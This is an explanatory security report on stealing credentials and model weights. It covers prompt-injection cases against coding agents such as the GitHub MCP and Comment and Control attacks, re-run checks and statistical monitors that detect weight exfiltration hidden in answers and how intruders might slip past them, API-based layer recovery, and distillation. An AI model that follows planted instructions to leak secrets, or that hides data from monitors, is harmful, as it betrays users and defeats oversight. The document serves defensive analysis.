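The malware that Elastic studied got around App-Bound Encryption without breaking it. Some of it read the cookies from Chrome's memory after Chrome had decrypted them, and some got Chrome or the Windows service to decrypt them. Elastic also found that these workarounds forced malware into behaviour that security software can detect more easily, so App-Bound Encryption still made theft harder. The same approach works less well against a key in a TPM, because the malware gets a signature instead of the key.

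### Relaying a live challenge

A relay fails if the attacker has only an imitation website, because the owner's browser sends the device the name of the site it is really connected to. Malware on the owner's computer can get around that protection by sending the device a relayed challenge with the genuine site's name, since the device relies on software to supply the name.

A successful relay may give the attacker a session that outlasts the malware. Device-bound sessions don't prevent this if the site creates a new key at login, because the attacker's browser would register a key on the attacker's computer. Ackerman and colleagues are developing a way to tie a session to a key the site already trusts, such as one in a hardware security key. The attacker would then need the owner's device for each renewal.

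The Nx attackers did not need a relay because they could copy their victims' credentials. Relays would become more attractive if hardware keys made copying impossible.

### Instructions planted in text that an agent reads

In a prompt injection attack, the agent reads the attacker's text while working and uses its own credentials to follow the instructions in it, so the attacker doesn't have to run any code on the owner's machine. A stronger credential can't prevent this because, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, no credential guarantees what an agent will do.

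Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) is the original account of the case in which an agent copied private GitHub material into a public repository. The researchers demonstrated the attack using GitHub's official MCP server and repositories they had set up themselves. They hid the instructions in an issue, GitHub's term for a bug report or request, and asked Claude 4 Opus to look through the open issues. The agent published the name of a private project and the demonstration user's salary, among other details.

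The agent never disclosed its GitHub token. The attack depended on the token's broad permissions, and a non-exportable key with the same permissions would have signed every request. It also combined access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out, which the software developer Willison calls a "lethal trifecta" in *GitHub MCP Exploited*. Making the credential impossible to copy would not have removed any of these three conditions.

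The Comment and Control attack did expose credentials. Aonan Guan developed it in 2026 with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. They tested coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub that run in automated jobs on GitHub. Instructions in titles and comments led the agents to collect API keys and tokens from their working environment and reveal them through GitHub. In most cases the job started automatically, so the victim didn't have to do anything.

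Comment and Control succeeded because the secrets were strings that the agent could read. A non-exportable key would have prevented that disclosure, since an agent can't post a key it can't read. But a hijacked agent can do harm without disclosing a key. *GitInject* (2026) notes that an injected instruction can make an agent approve a malicious code change or add a back door to a project's build settings. A September 2026 search of GitHub found roughly 30,300 workflow files (which set up automated jobs) that referred to Anthropic's agent, 2,200 to OpenAI's and 1,600 to Google's. These figures indicate how widely developers use such agents, but not how many of the jobs are vulnerable.

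The companies' fixes for Comment and Control were narrow. Anthropic rated the flaw critical and blocked one of the agent's tools, while Google added warnings to the model's instructions. Guan told SecurityWeek that neither change removed the cause, because the agents still read strangers' text in the same place where they had powerful tools and secrets. GitHub called the problem a known architectural limitation.

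### What an attacker loses without a copy

Supporters of hardware keys reply that an attacker without a copy of the key has to stay connected to the owner's machine and loses access when the owner removes the malware. Suppose malware infects a developer's laptop just after the developer logs in to an AI service, and security software removes it eight hours later.

If the service uses an ordinary 30-day session token, the malware copies it within a minute and the malware's operator puts the token up for sale. A buyer can try to use it with an anti-detect browser, one of the criminal tools that Okta describes. The operator can sell the same token to several people. Removing the malware doesn't invalidate the token, which works for the rest of the 30 days unless someone revokes it.

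If the service ties the session to the laptop's TPM and issues five-minute cookies, the malware can get new cookies for as long as it runs. After the malware is removed, the last cookie works for at most five more minutes. The table also covers malware that copies what it can and deletes itself after one minute. The costs assume the thief spends $28,600 a day, the average in the theft from METR.

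| | Copied 30-day token | Device-bound session |
|---|---|---|
| Use if the malware runs for one minute | 30 days | About 6 minutes |
| Use if the malware runs for eight hours | 30 days | About 8 hours and 5 minutes |
| Cost after one minute of malware | About $858,000 | About $120 |
| Cost after eight hours of malware | About $858,000 | About $9,600 |
| Where the thief can use it | Any computer | Any computer for five minutes; renewal only through the laptop |

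Most of this difference disappears if the company revokes the developer's sessions when it removes the malware, because the copied token then stops working. But owners often don't learn of a theft in time to revoke anything, as happened after the Nx attack. A device-bound session expires even if nobody knows a thief was using it.

The attacker could sell access to the infected laptop instead of the token. Buyers would then have to share one machine, and they would all lose access whenever the developer closed it.

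The device-bound session helps much less if the attacker wants data. At 10 MB per second, malware could download 288 GB in eight hours, and the attacker would keep that data after the malware was removed. The attacker could also use those hours to create a new API key in the developer's account, which would still work once the malware was gone. Services can reduce this risk by requiring a fresh login with a physical security key before they issue an API key.

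An attacker who needs the owner's device for every signature may also leave better evidence. Ganesan's authenticator would record each request it signed or refused. Each record would include a hash of the one before, so deleting a record would break the chain. Each signature would also carry the latest hash, giving the services their own evidence of what the chain contained. An attacker with administrator rights could stop the authenticator, but that would leave a gap in the records. The records would be less useful against prompt injection, because a hijacked agent's request looks like the agent's other requests.

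### Keeping credentials in a separate process

Developers can keep credentials out of an agent's reach by storing them in a separate program. An agent that tries to hide secrets from itself may leave a way to read them. Microsoft found that Anthropic's coding agent for GitHub removed secrets from the environment of the commands it ran, but its file-reading tool could still read the API key.

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) proposes a credential wallet that runs as its own process and accepts only a few fixed kinds of request. The wallet returns the same message for every refusal, so an attacker can't work out its rules from the refusals. It can also send signed credentials straight to the service and return to the agent only whether the service accepted them. This keeps the credentials out of the model's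 context (the text it is working on), where injected instructions might get the model to reveal them.

A wallet would have prevented the agents in Comment and Control from posting their keys. It wouldn't have stopped the agent in Invariant Labs' demonstration, which only needed to use its access. Malware may also be able to send requests to the wallet, which, like Chrome, would have difficulty telling a genuine program from an impostor. Subramanian and Sengupta haven't measured how well their design works.

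### Fixing the destination

Ganesan's rule stops the model from choosing which service a signature is for. It would not have helped against either GitHub attack, because the agents were supposed to connect to GitHub and the attackers read the results there. Attackers can do the same with any service where strangers can see what the agent writes.

### Mandates that limit actions and time

A mandate is a signed statement of what an agent may do. In Ganesan's version, a person signs it with a passkey. It names the agent's key, the services and actions it covers, and an expiry date. The authenticator refuses to sign anything outside the mandate, and the service checks again.

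Mandates can also limit what one agent passes on to another. Subramanian and Sengupta give the example of a travel agent program that has a $5,000 budget and gives a flight-booking agent $1,500 and permission to hold seats but not yet to pay for them. The airline checks that each grant is narrower than the one before. If planted text later hijacks the flight agent, the agent can't spend the hotel money. Once it has permission to pay, though, it could still waste the $1,500 on the wrong flight.

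Ganesan judges that a mandate naming particular repositories would have contained the GitHub MCP attack, but that depends on which ones the user names. A developer who works in both a public and a private repository may name both, and the attack could then succeed within the mandate. Invariant Labs recommends a stricter rule that lets an agent use only one repository per session. Under that rule, an agent that has read a public issue can't open a private repository until a new session starts, but it also can't do legitimate work that needs both.

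If services rely on tokens that last about five minutes, a hijacked agent can keep acting for up to that long after its mandate is withdrawn. Services can instead check every grant in the chain before each action, but these checks take longer as the chain grows.

### Human approval of single actions

For the most dangerous actions, Ganesan's authenticator would send a summary to a person's phone. The person's passkey signs a hash of the exact request, so malware can't reuse the approval for a different one. This would have been a serious obstacle to the Shai-Hulud worm, which published infected packages from developers' own machines. If the only protection had been a non-exportable key, the worm might still have used it to sign, but a developer who received an unexpected request to publish could refuse it.

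Approval works only if people read what they approve. Claude Desktop asked for confirmation of each tool call by default at the time of Invariant Labs' demonstration, but many users had already chosen "Always Allow". At ten seconds per approval, an agent that makes 300 calls a day would take up 50 minutes of someone's time. Ganesan would therefore require approval only for the actions listed in the mandate, and says user studies are needed to find out whether people review even those carefully. A short summary such as "Publish version 2.4" may also hide the problem, because it looks the same whether or not someone has added a back door to the code.

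### Data from before and after device binding

Companies that adopt device-bound sessions could settle much of this disagreement by publishing how many account takeovers they had before and after. Okta expects the technology to have a "measurable impact", but Google gave no figures when it reported on its own use.

Device binding may lead attackers to switch from copying tokens to misusing the owner's machine, so a count of stolen sessions isn't enough to judge how well it works. Suppose a service has 1,000 takeovers a year, 950 with copied tokens and 50 through the owner's machine. If device binding cuts the 950 to 50 and nothing else changes, total takeovers fall by 90%. If takeovers through the owner's machine also rise to 500, the total falls by only 45%. The service would need to report the number of each kind of takeover, how long each takeover lasted and what the attacker took.

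Google could get stronger evidence by turning on the protection for a random half of eligible accounts and comparing the two groups. The comparison would have to run for much longer than two months, because a study of App-Bound Encryption that ended in early September 2024 would have missed the workarounds that Elastic found later that month.

Agents need a different test, since nobody has fully built Ganesan's design. Researchers could run the same prompt injections against agents that hold ordinary tokens and agents that use a separate authenticator, then count disclosed credentials and harmful actions separately. If the authenticator cut disclosures to almost zero but harmful actions stayed about as common, developers would do better to narrow agents' mandates than to strengthen the hardware.

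## Can a model be copied through its own answers?

Even if a developer keeps its keys in hardware, encrypts its weights and limits how fast other data leaves its network, it still has to send the model's answers to customers, and attackers can exploit those answers in two ways. An intruder who controls the server running the model can hide pieces of the weights in its answers, which an accomplice posing as a customer can collect. A customer with no access to the server can save the model's answers and use them to train a rival model.

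A developer can look for data that an intruder has hidden in a model's answers by checking whether the model would have produced each answer. This check can't detect an ordinary customer who is copying the model, because nobody has altered the answers that customer receives.

### How a re-run check works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a score. The software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total:

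expected token = the token i with the largest value of lᵢ + T × gᵢ

Here l is the model's score, g is the random number, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the answers are. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always produces the same sequence. So a developer who commits to a seed before the model answers also fixes which token should appear at each position.

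In a re-run check, a trusted server uses the same weights, prompt and seed to compute the expected tokens, then compares them with those the customer received. An intruder who changes tokens to carry hidden data causes mismatches. The server can process the prompt and the finished answer in a single pass, which is typically 3 to 10 times faster than generating text, according to Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*.

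Honest servers cause mismatches too. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends on the type of GPU, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. Suppose the totals for "sat" and "slept" are 2.61 and 2.60. A rounding difference of 0.02 could reverse their order, and the re-run would then produce a different word.

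Such close ties are uncommon. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) tested three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and found that over 98% of tokens matched. Where a token differed, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives. The paper's check is mainly meant to show whether a provider is running the model it advertises. It measures how far the served token's total fell short of the expected token's total, so a near tie counts for little. With 300 tokens of output, the check could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a copy compressed to four bits per parameter.

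Smaller changes were harder to detect, and some took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to find. Once Karvonen and colleagues allowed for differences between two types of NVIDIA GPU, the standard score couldn't reliably detect a slight rise in temperature on the largest model. A developer looking for hidden data has the same difficulty, because an intruder can hide data more easily when honest re-runs disagree more often. Checking on the same hardware and software as the original server reduces the problem.

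A cryptographic proof that the server ran the model correctly would remove the need for a trusted re-run. But Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 44 minutes to generate the proof for a single token from a 7-billion-parameter model.

### How much an intruder can hide

Rinberg and colleagues describe the theft as a game, so that they can limit what any intruder could achieve instead of testing one method at a time:

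1. A referee picks a seed and a random string of n bits, which represents the weights.
2. The intruder, who knows both, writes an answer.
3. The checker examines the answer and may block it.
4. If the answer gets through, the accomplice tries to work out the string from it.

The attackers win only if the accomplice recovers every bit. A good checker rarely blocks an honest answer and keeps the attackers' chance of winning close to a blind guess. In one version of the game, the accomplice also knows the seed, which makes the theft easier.

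The limit depends on how many tokens the checker would accept at each position. If it would accept A tokens, the intruder can send at most log₂A bits there, so the intruder can't send anything where only one token is acceptable. If the checker would accept two tokens at 2% of positions and one everywhere else, the intruder could send at most 0.02 bits per token on average, compared with about 16 bits if nobody checked. The attackers might do better by finding prompts that lead to more positions with several acceptable tokens.

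Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest, they calculated that the check would cut an intruder's capacity to less than 0.5% of the original. Stealing 1 TB would then take more than 200 days instead of one. The calculation assumes that the intruder uses every choice the checker leaves open, so a real theft would probably be slower.

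It also depends on several conditions:

- The intruder has not taken over the checking server, and that server can't leak the weights itself.
- A tamper-proof log records every request, answer and seed, and no answer leaves without a matching request.
- The attackers can't choose the seed or predict which answers the developer will re-run.
- The intruder has no other way to send data out, such as varying the delay between tokens.

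An intruder skilled enough to take over the main server may also attack the log or the checking server. The checking server doesn't have to serve customers quickly, so developers can make it easier to defend by keeping its software simple and almost cutting it off from other networks. It can also check a random sample instead of every answer. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

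The false-alarm rate is less clear, because the paper's abstract gives it as below 1% of tokens, while its list of contributions gives 0.01%. A service producing a million tokens per second would have up to 10,000 false alarms a second at the first rate and about 100 at the second.

Commercial services may also produce more innocent mismatches than these experiments did. Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the same prompt 1,000 times with the same seed. The answers branched at about 5% of points, compared with 0.2% for a Llama model on their own equipment.

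### Adding up weak evidence

A patient intruder can change so few tokens that no single answer looks suspicious. A developer could raise an alarm at the first very unlikely token, but an honest server will eventually produce one. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the developer would expect seven false alarms in 70,000 tokens from an honest server.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, combine the evidence from many answers instead. They look for mismatches that rounding is unlikely to explain. On a re-run, roughly 10–40% of honest tokens differed in the closest ties, but fewer than 0.1% differed where the expected token had the widest lead. Their monitor therefore sets A to 1 if an answer contains at least one mismatch where the lead was larger than a set amount, and to 0 otherwise.

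The monitor starts with evidence of 1 and updates it after each answer:

new evidence = old evidence × (1 + λ(A − q))

The developer measures q beforehand as a cautious estimate of how often honest answers trigger the event. The value λ sets how strongly the monitor reacts. Before processing each answer, the monitor raises λ if earlier answers have triggered the event more often than q, and otherwise sets it to zero. It also caps λ at 0.5/q so that one answer that doesn't trigger the event can't cut the evidence by more than half.

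If q is 0.02, the cap is 25. At that setting an event multiplies the evidence by 25.5, and its absence multiplies it by 0.5. Two events in a row would take the evidence from 1 to 650, well past the alarm level of 200. An honest server that triggers the event in 2% of answers gets an average multiplier of:

0.02 × 25.5 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 1

The evidence behaves like the money of a gambler who makes only fair bets. A gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching $200, so the monitor has at most a 0.5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, or 1% after allowing for the chance that q is too low. The full version averages seven such calculations, each with a different minimum lead, so a single calculation may need to reach 1,400 to raise the alarm by itself.

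Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on 1,000 streams of 250 answers for each model and each type of attack. Some intruders knew the seed and others didn't. An intruder with the seed can limit changes to places where honest mismatches are common, but can then send less data. The researchers tested three rates for this intruder:

| Model | Without the seed: median answers before an alarm | With the seed: streams caught at the low, middle and high rates | Highest rate with the seed |
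|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0%, 46%, 100% | 0.036 bits per token |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0%, 0%, 2% | 0.046 bits per token |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 6%, 100%, 100% | 0.047 bits per token |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0.030 bits per token |

The monitor caught the intruder who lacked the seed in every stream. It did much worse against an intruder who had the seed on OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. These two models had three to four times as many innocent mismatches as the other two. Both use only some of their specialised parts for each token, and small rounding differences might change which ones. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that four models are too few to show that this design is the cause.

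Keeping the seed away from the server that holds the weights would probably help more than refining the statistics. The developer could have a separate, isolated component choose each token. But an intruder with full control of the server might still find the seed, so the researchers don't assume it stays secret.

No honest stream raised an alarm. By comparison, stopping at the first very suspicious token, using scores from Rinberg and colleagues, set off false alarms in at least 98% of honest streams and missed every intruder without the seed. They had left developers to decide how to combine the scores, so this tests only one simple way of using them.

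The 1,000 honest streams for each model are reshuffled selections from the same 250 answers, so they provide less evidence than 1,000 separate tests. The mathematical guarantee is stronger, but it applies only while the prompts, model, hardware and software resemble those the developer used to measure q. Developers change these often, and each time they would have to measure q again on a server they know is clean. If an intruder were already on the server during the measurement, the monitor would treat the hidden data as normal.

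The test was also too short to show whether the intruders that escaped detection would have stayed hidden. Some might have raised an alarm after 1,000 or 10,000 answers, but others might never have done so, because evidence doesn't build up against an intruder that triggers the event less often than q. The researchers estimated q from 125 answers per model, so few that an event they never saw would still get a q of about 5.6%. With 1,000 answers and no events, q would fall to about 0.7%, and an intruder would have to trigger the event less often than that to keep evidence from building up.

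### What 0.03 bits per token can carry

An intruder would need 2.7 × 10¹⁴ tokens to send 1 TB at 0.03 bits per token, about the highest rate tested on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The table shows how long different thefts would take if a service produced a million tokens per second and the intruder used all of them.

| What the intruder sends | Tokens needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A 256-bit key | About 8,500 | Less than a hundredth of a second |
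| A 1 MB document | About 270 million | About 4 minutes |
| 1 TB of weights | About 270 trillion | About 8.5 years |

An intruder who controlled only some of the servers would take longer. By the time they had copied 1 TB, the developer would probably have replaced the model several times. If intruders can't exceed this rate without raising an alarm, the re-run check makes it impractical to steal a whole large model through its answers. The researchers monitored 250 answers, and the theft would take roughly a trillion of the same length, so nobody has shown that intruders could sustain even this rate.

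The check protects small secrets much less. A 256-bit key would fit in 17 answers of 500 tokens. The 250 test answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B contained about 70,000 tokens, enough for an intruder to send about 2,100 bits, or eight such keys, without raising an alarm in any stream.

Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who steals an encrypted backup of the weights and then needs only its decryption key, which is far smaller than the weights. If the server running the model has that key, the attacker can send it out in a few seconds of normal traffic. The developer can prevent this by encrypting each stored copy with a different key and keeping the keys for backups off the servers that answer customers.

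The remaining way to shrink the channel is to remove the rounding differences. Karvonen and colleagues cite work showing that, with the right software, identical hardware can repeat an answer exactly. A developer could then treat any mismatch as a fault or an attack. Exact repetition is harder for a company that runs its model on several types of chip or frequently changes its software for speed.

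### Recovering weights with questions

A customer can learn something about the weights without breaking into a server. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed how to recover the final layer of a commercial model through its API. This layer turns the model's internal numbers into a score for each possible token.

The method relies on linear algebra. If the final layer turns h numbers into scores for 100,000 tokens, those scores can vary in only h independent ways. Someone who collects enough scores can find h, the model's width, and then reconstruct the layer, apart from an ambiguity about how the model arranges its internal numbers. Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layers of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 and found that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo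 and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost less than $2,000.

This was a real theft of weights, but of only a small part of the model. In a model with a trillion parameters, a width of 10,000 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the final layer would contain a billion parameters, or 0.1% of the total. The method doesn't recover the earlier layers, which perform most of the model's computation.

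The attack depended on detailed information about token scores, so OpenAI and Google changed their APIs. Providers have since become more cautious about releasing these scores. When Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues checked in August 2026, Anthropic's API had no field for them, OpenAI didn't list them as a feature of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Google was phasing them out for Gemini 3 models. Withholding the scores would also stop the accomplice in their experiments from reading the hidden data, though an intruder could switch to a slower method that needs only the text.

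### Distillation copies behaviour

A company that wants a model's abilities may not need its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many prompts, saves the answers and trains another model to give similar ones. Developers often do this with their own models to make a smaller, cheaper version. The new model has its own weights and can have a different architecture, so distillation imitates the original model rather than duplicating it. The new model's abilities don't exactly match the original's, and they depend on which prompts the developer sends.

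Distillation needs far less data than copying the weights. A billion tokens of answers take up about 4 GB, or 0.4% of the size of a 1 TB model. At an assumed price of $20 per million tokens, they would cost $20,000. An egress limit wouldn't stop the imitator, because the data leaves as normal answers. Rinberg and colleagues say that distillation requires "an entirely different set of defenses".

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on a large scale. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They allege, for example, that Moonshot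 used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They also say the companies used proxies and shared subscriptions to get around regional restrictions and usage limits, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, which is harder to establish than their use of it. Developers usually begin by training a large model on trillions of tokens of ordinary text, and a few billion tokens of answers can't replace that stage. The answers are more useful in later training, when developers teach a model to reason, write code or use tools, the skills the agencies say the companies targeted.

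Some of the dates in the advisory are also inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 by distilling a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025. The list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, months after the first version of R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the advisory's account of DeepSeek can't be entirely right as written.

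*Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) reports that none of the six companies immediately answered Bloomberg's request for comment. The next day, China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and described distillation as "a common practice" that American companies also use, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry also said the advisory politicizes a normal technical and commercial issue, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026).

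The ministry is right that the practice isn't limited to China. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* mentions OpenAI's statement that Elon Musk admitted in court to using its models' output to train models at xAI, the developer of Grok. But the agencies also object to how the Chinese companies got access. A company can use a common training method and still break a provider's terms by hiding its location or identity.

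### Making distillation harder

A provider can't tell from one answer whether the customer plans to read it or train on it, so it has to look at patterns of use. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists several warning signs from CISA's advisory, including accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that reach their limits almost immediately, and groups of accounts that act in coordination. An honest company whose AI agents run nonstop could match the first sign, and a large imitator could avoid the second by spreading its requests across enough accounts.

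The agencies also recommend that providers make their answers less useful to suspected imitators. A provider could show less of the model's reasoning, vary its style or switch the customer to a weaker model without saying so. This lowers the value of the data without alerting the imitator, who might otherwise open new accounts. But the agencies say the Chinese companies already test answer quality to detect such measures.

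An honest customer who is wrongly suspected might pay for the best model and unknowingly receive a worse one. Karvonen and colleagues designed their check to reveal this kind of substitution, but customers can't use it on a closed model because they can't re-run the model without its weights. A provider could reduce the harm by first asking heavy users to verify their identity and weakening answers only when it has stronger evidence. Banning an imitator later can stop further requests, but the imitator keeps its saved answers and any model it has trained on them.
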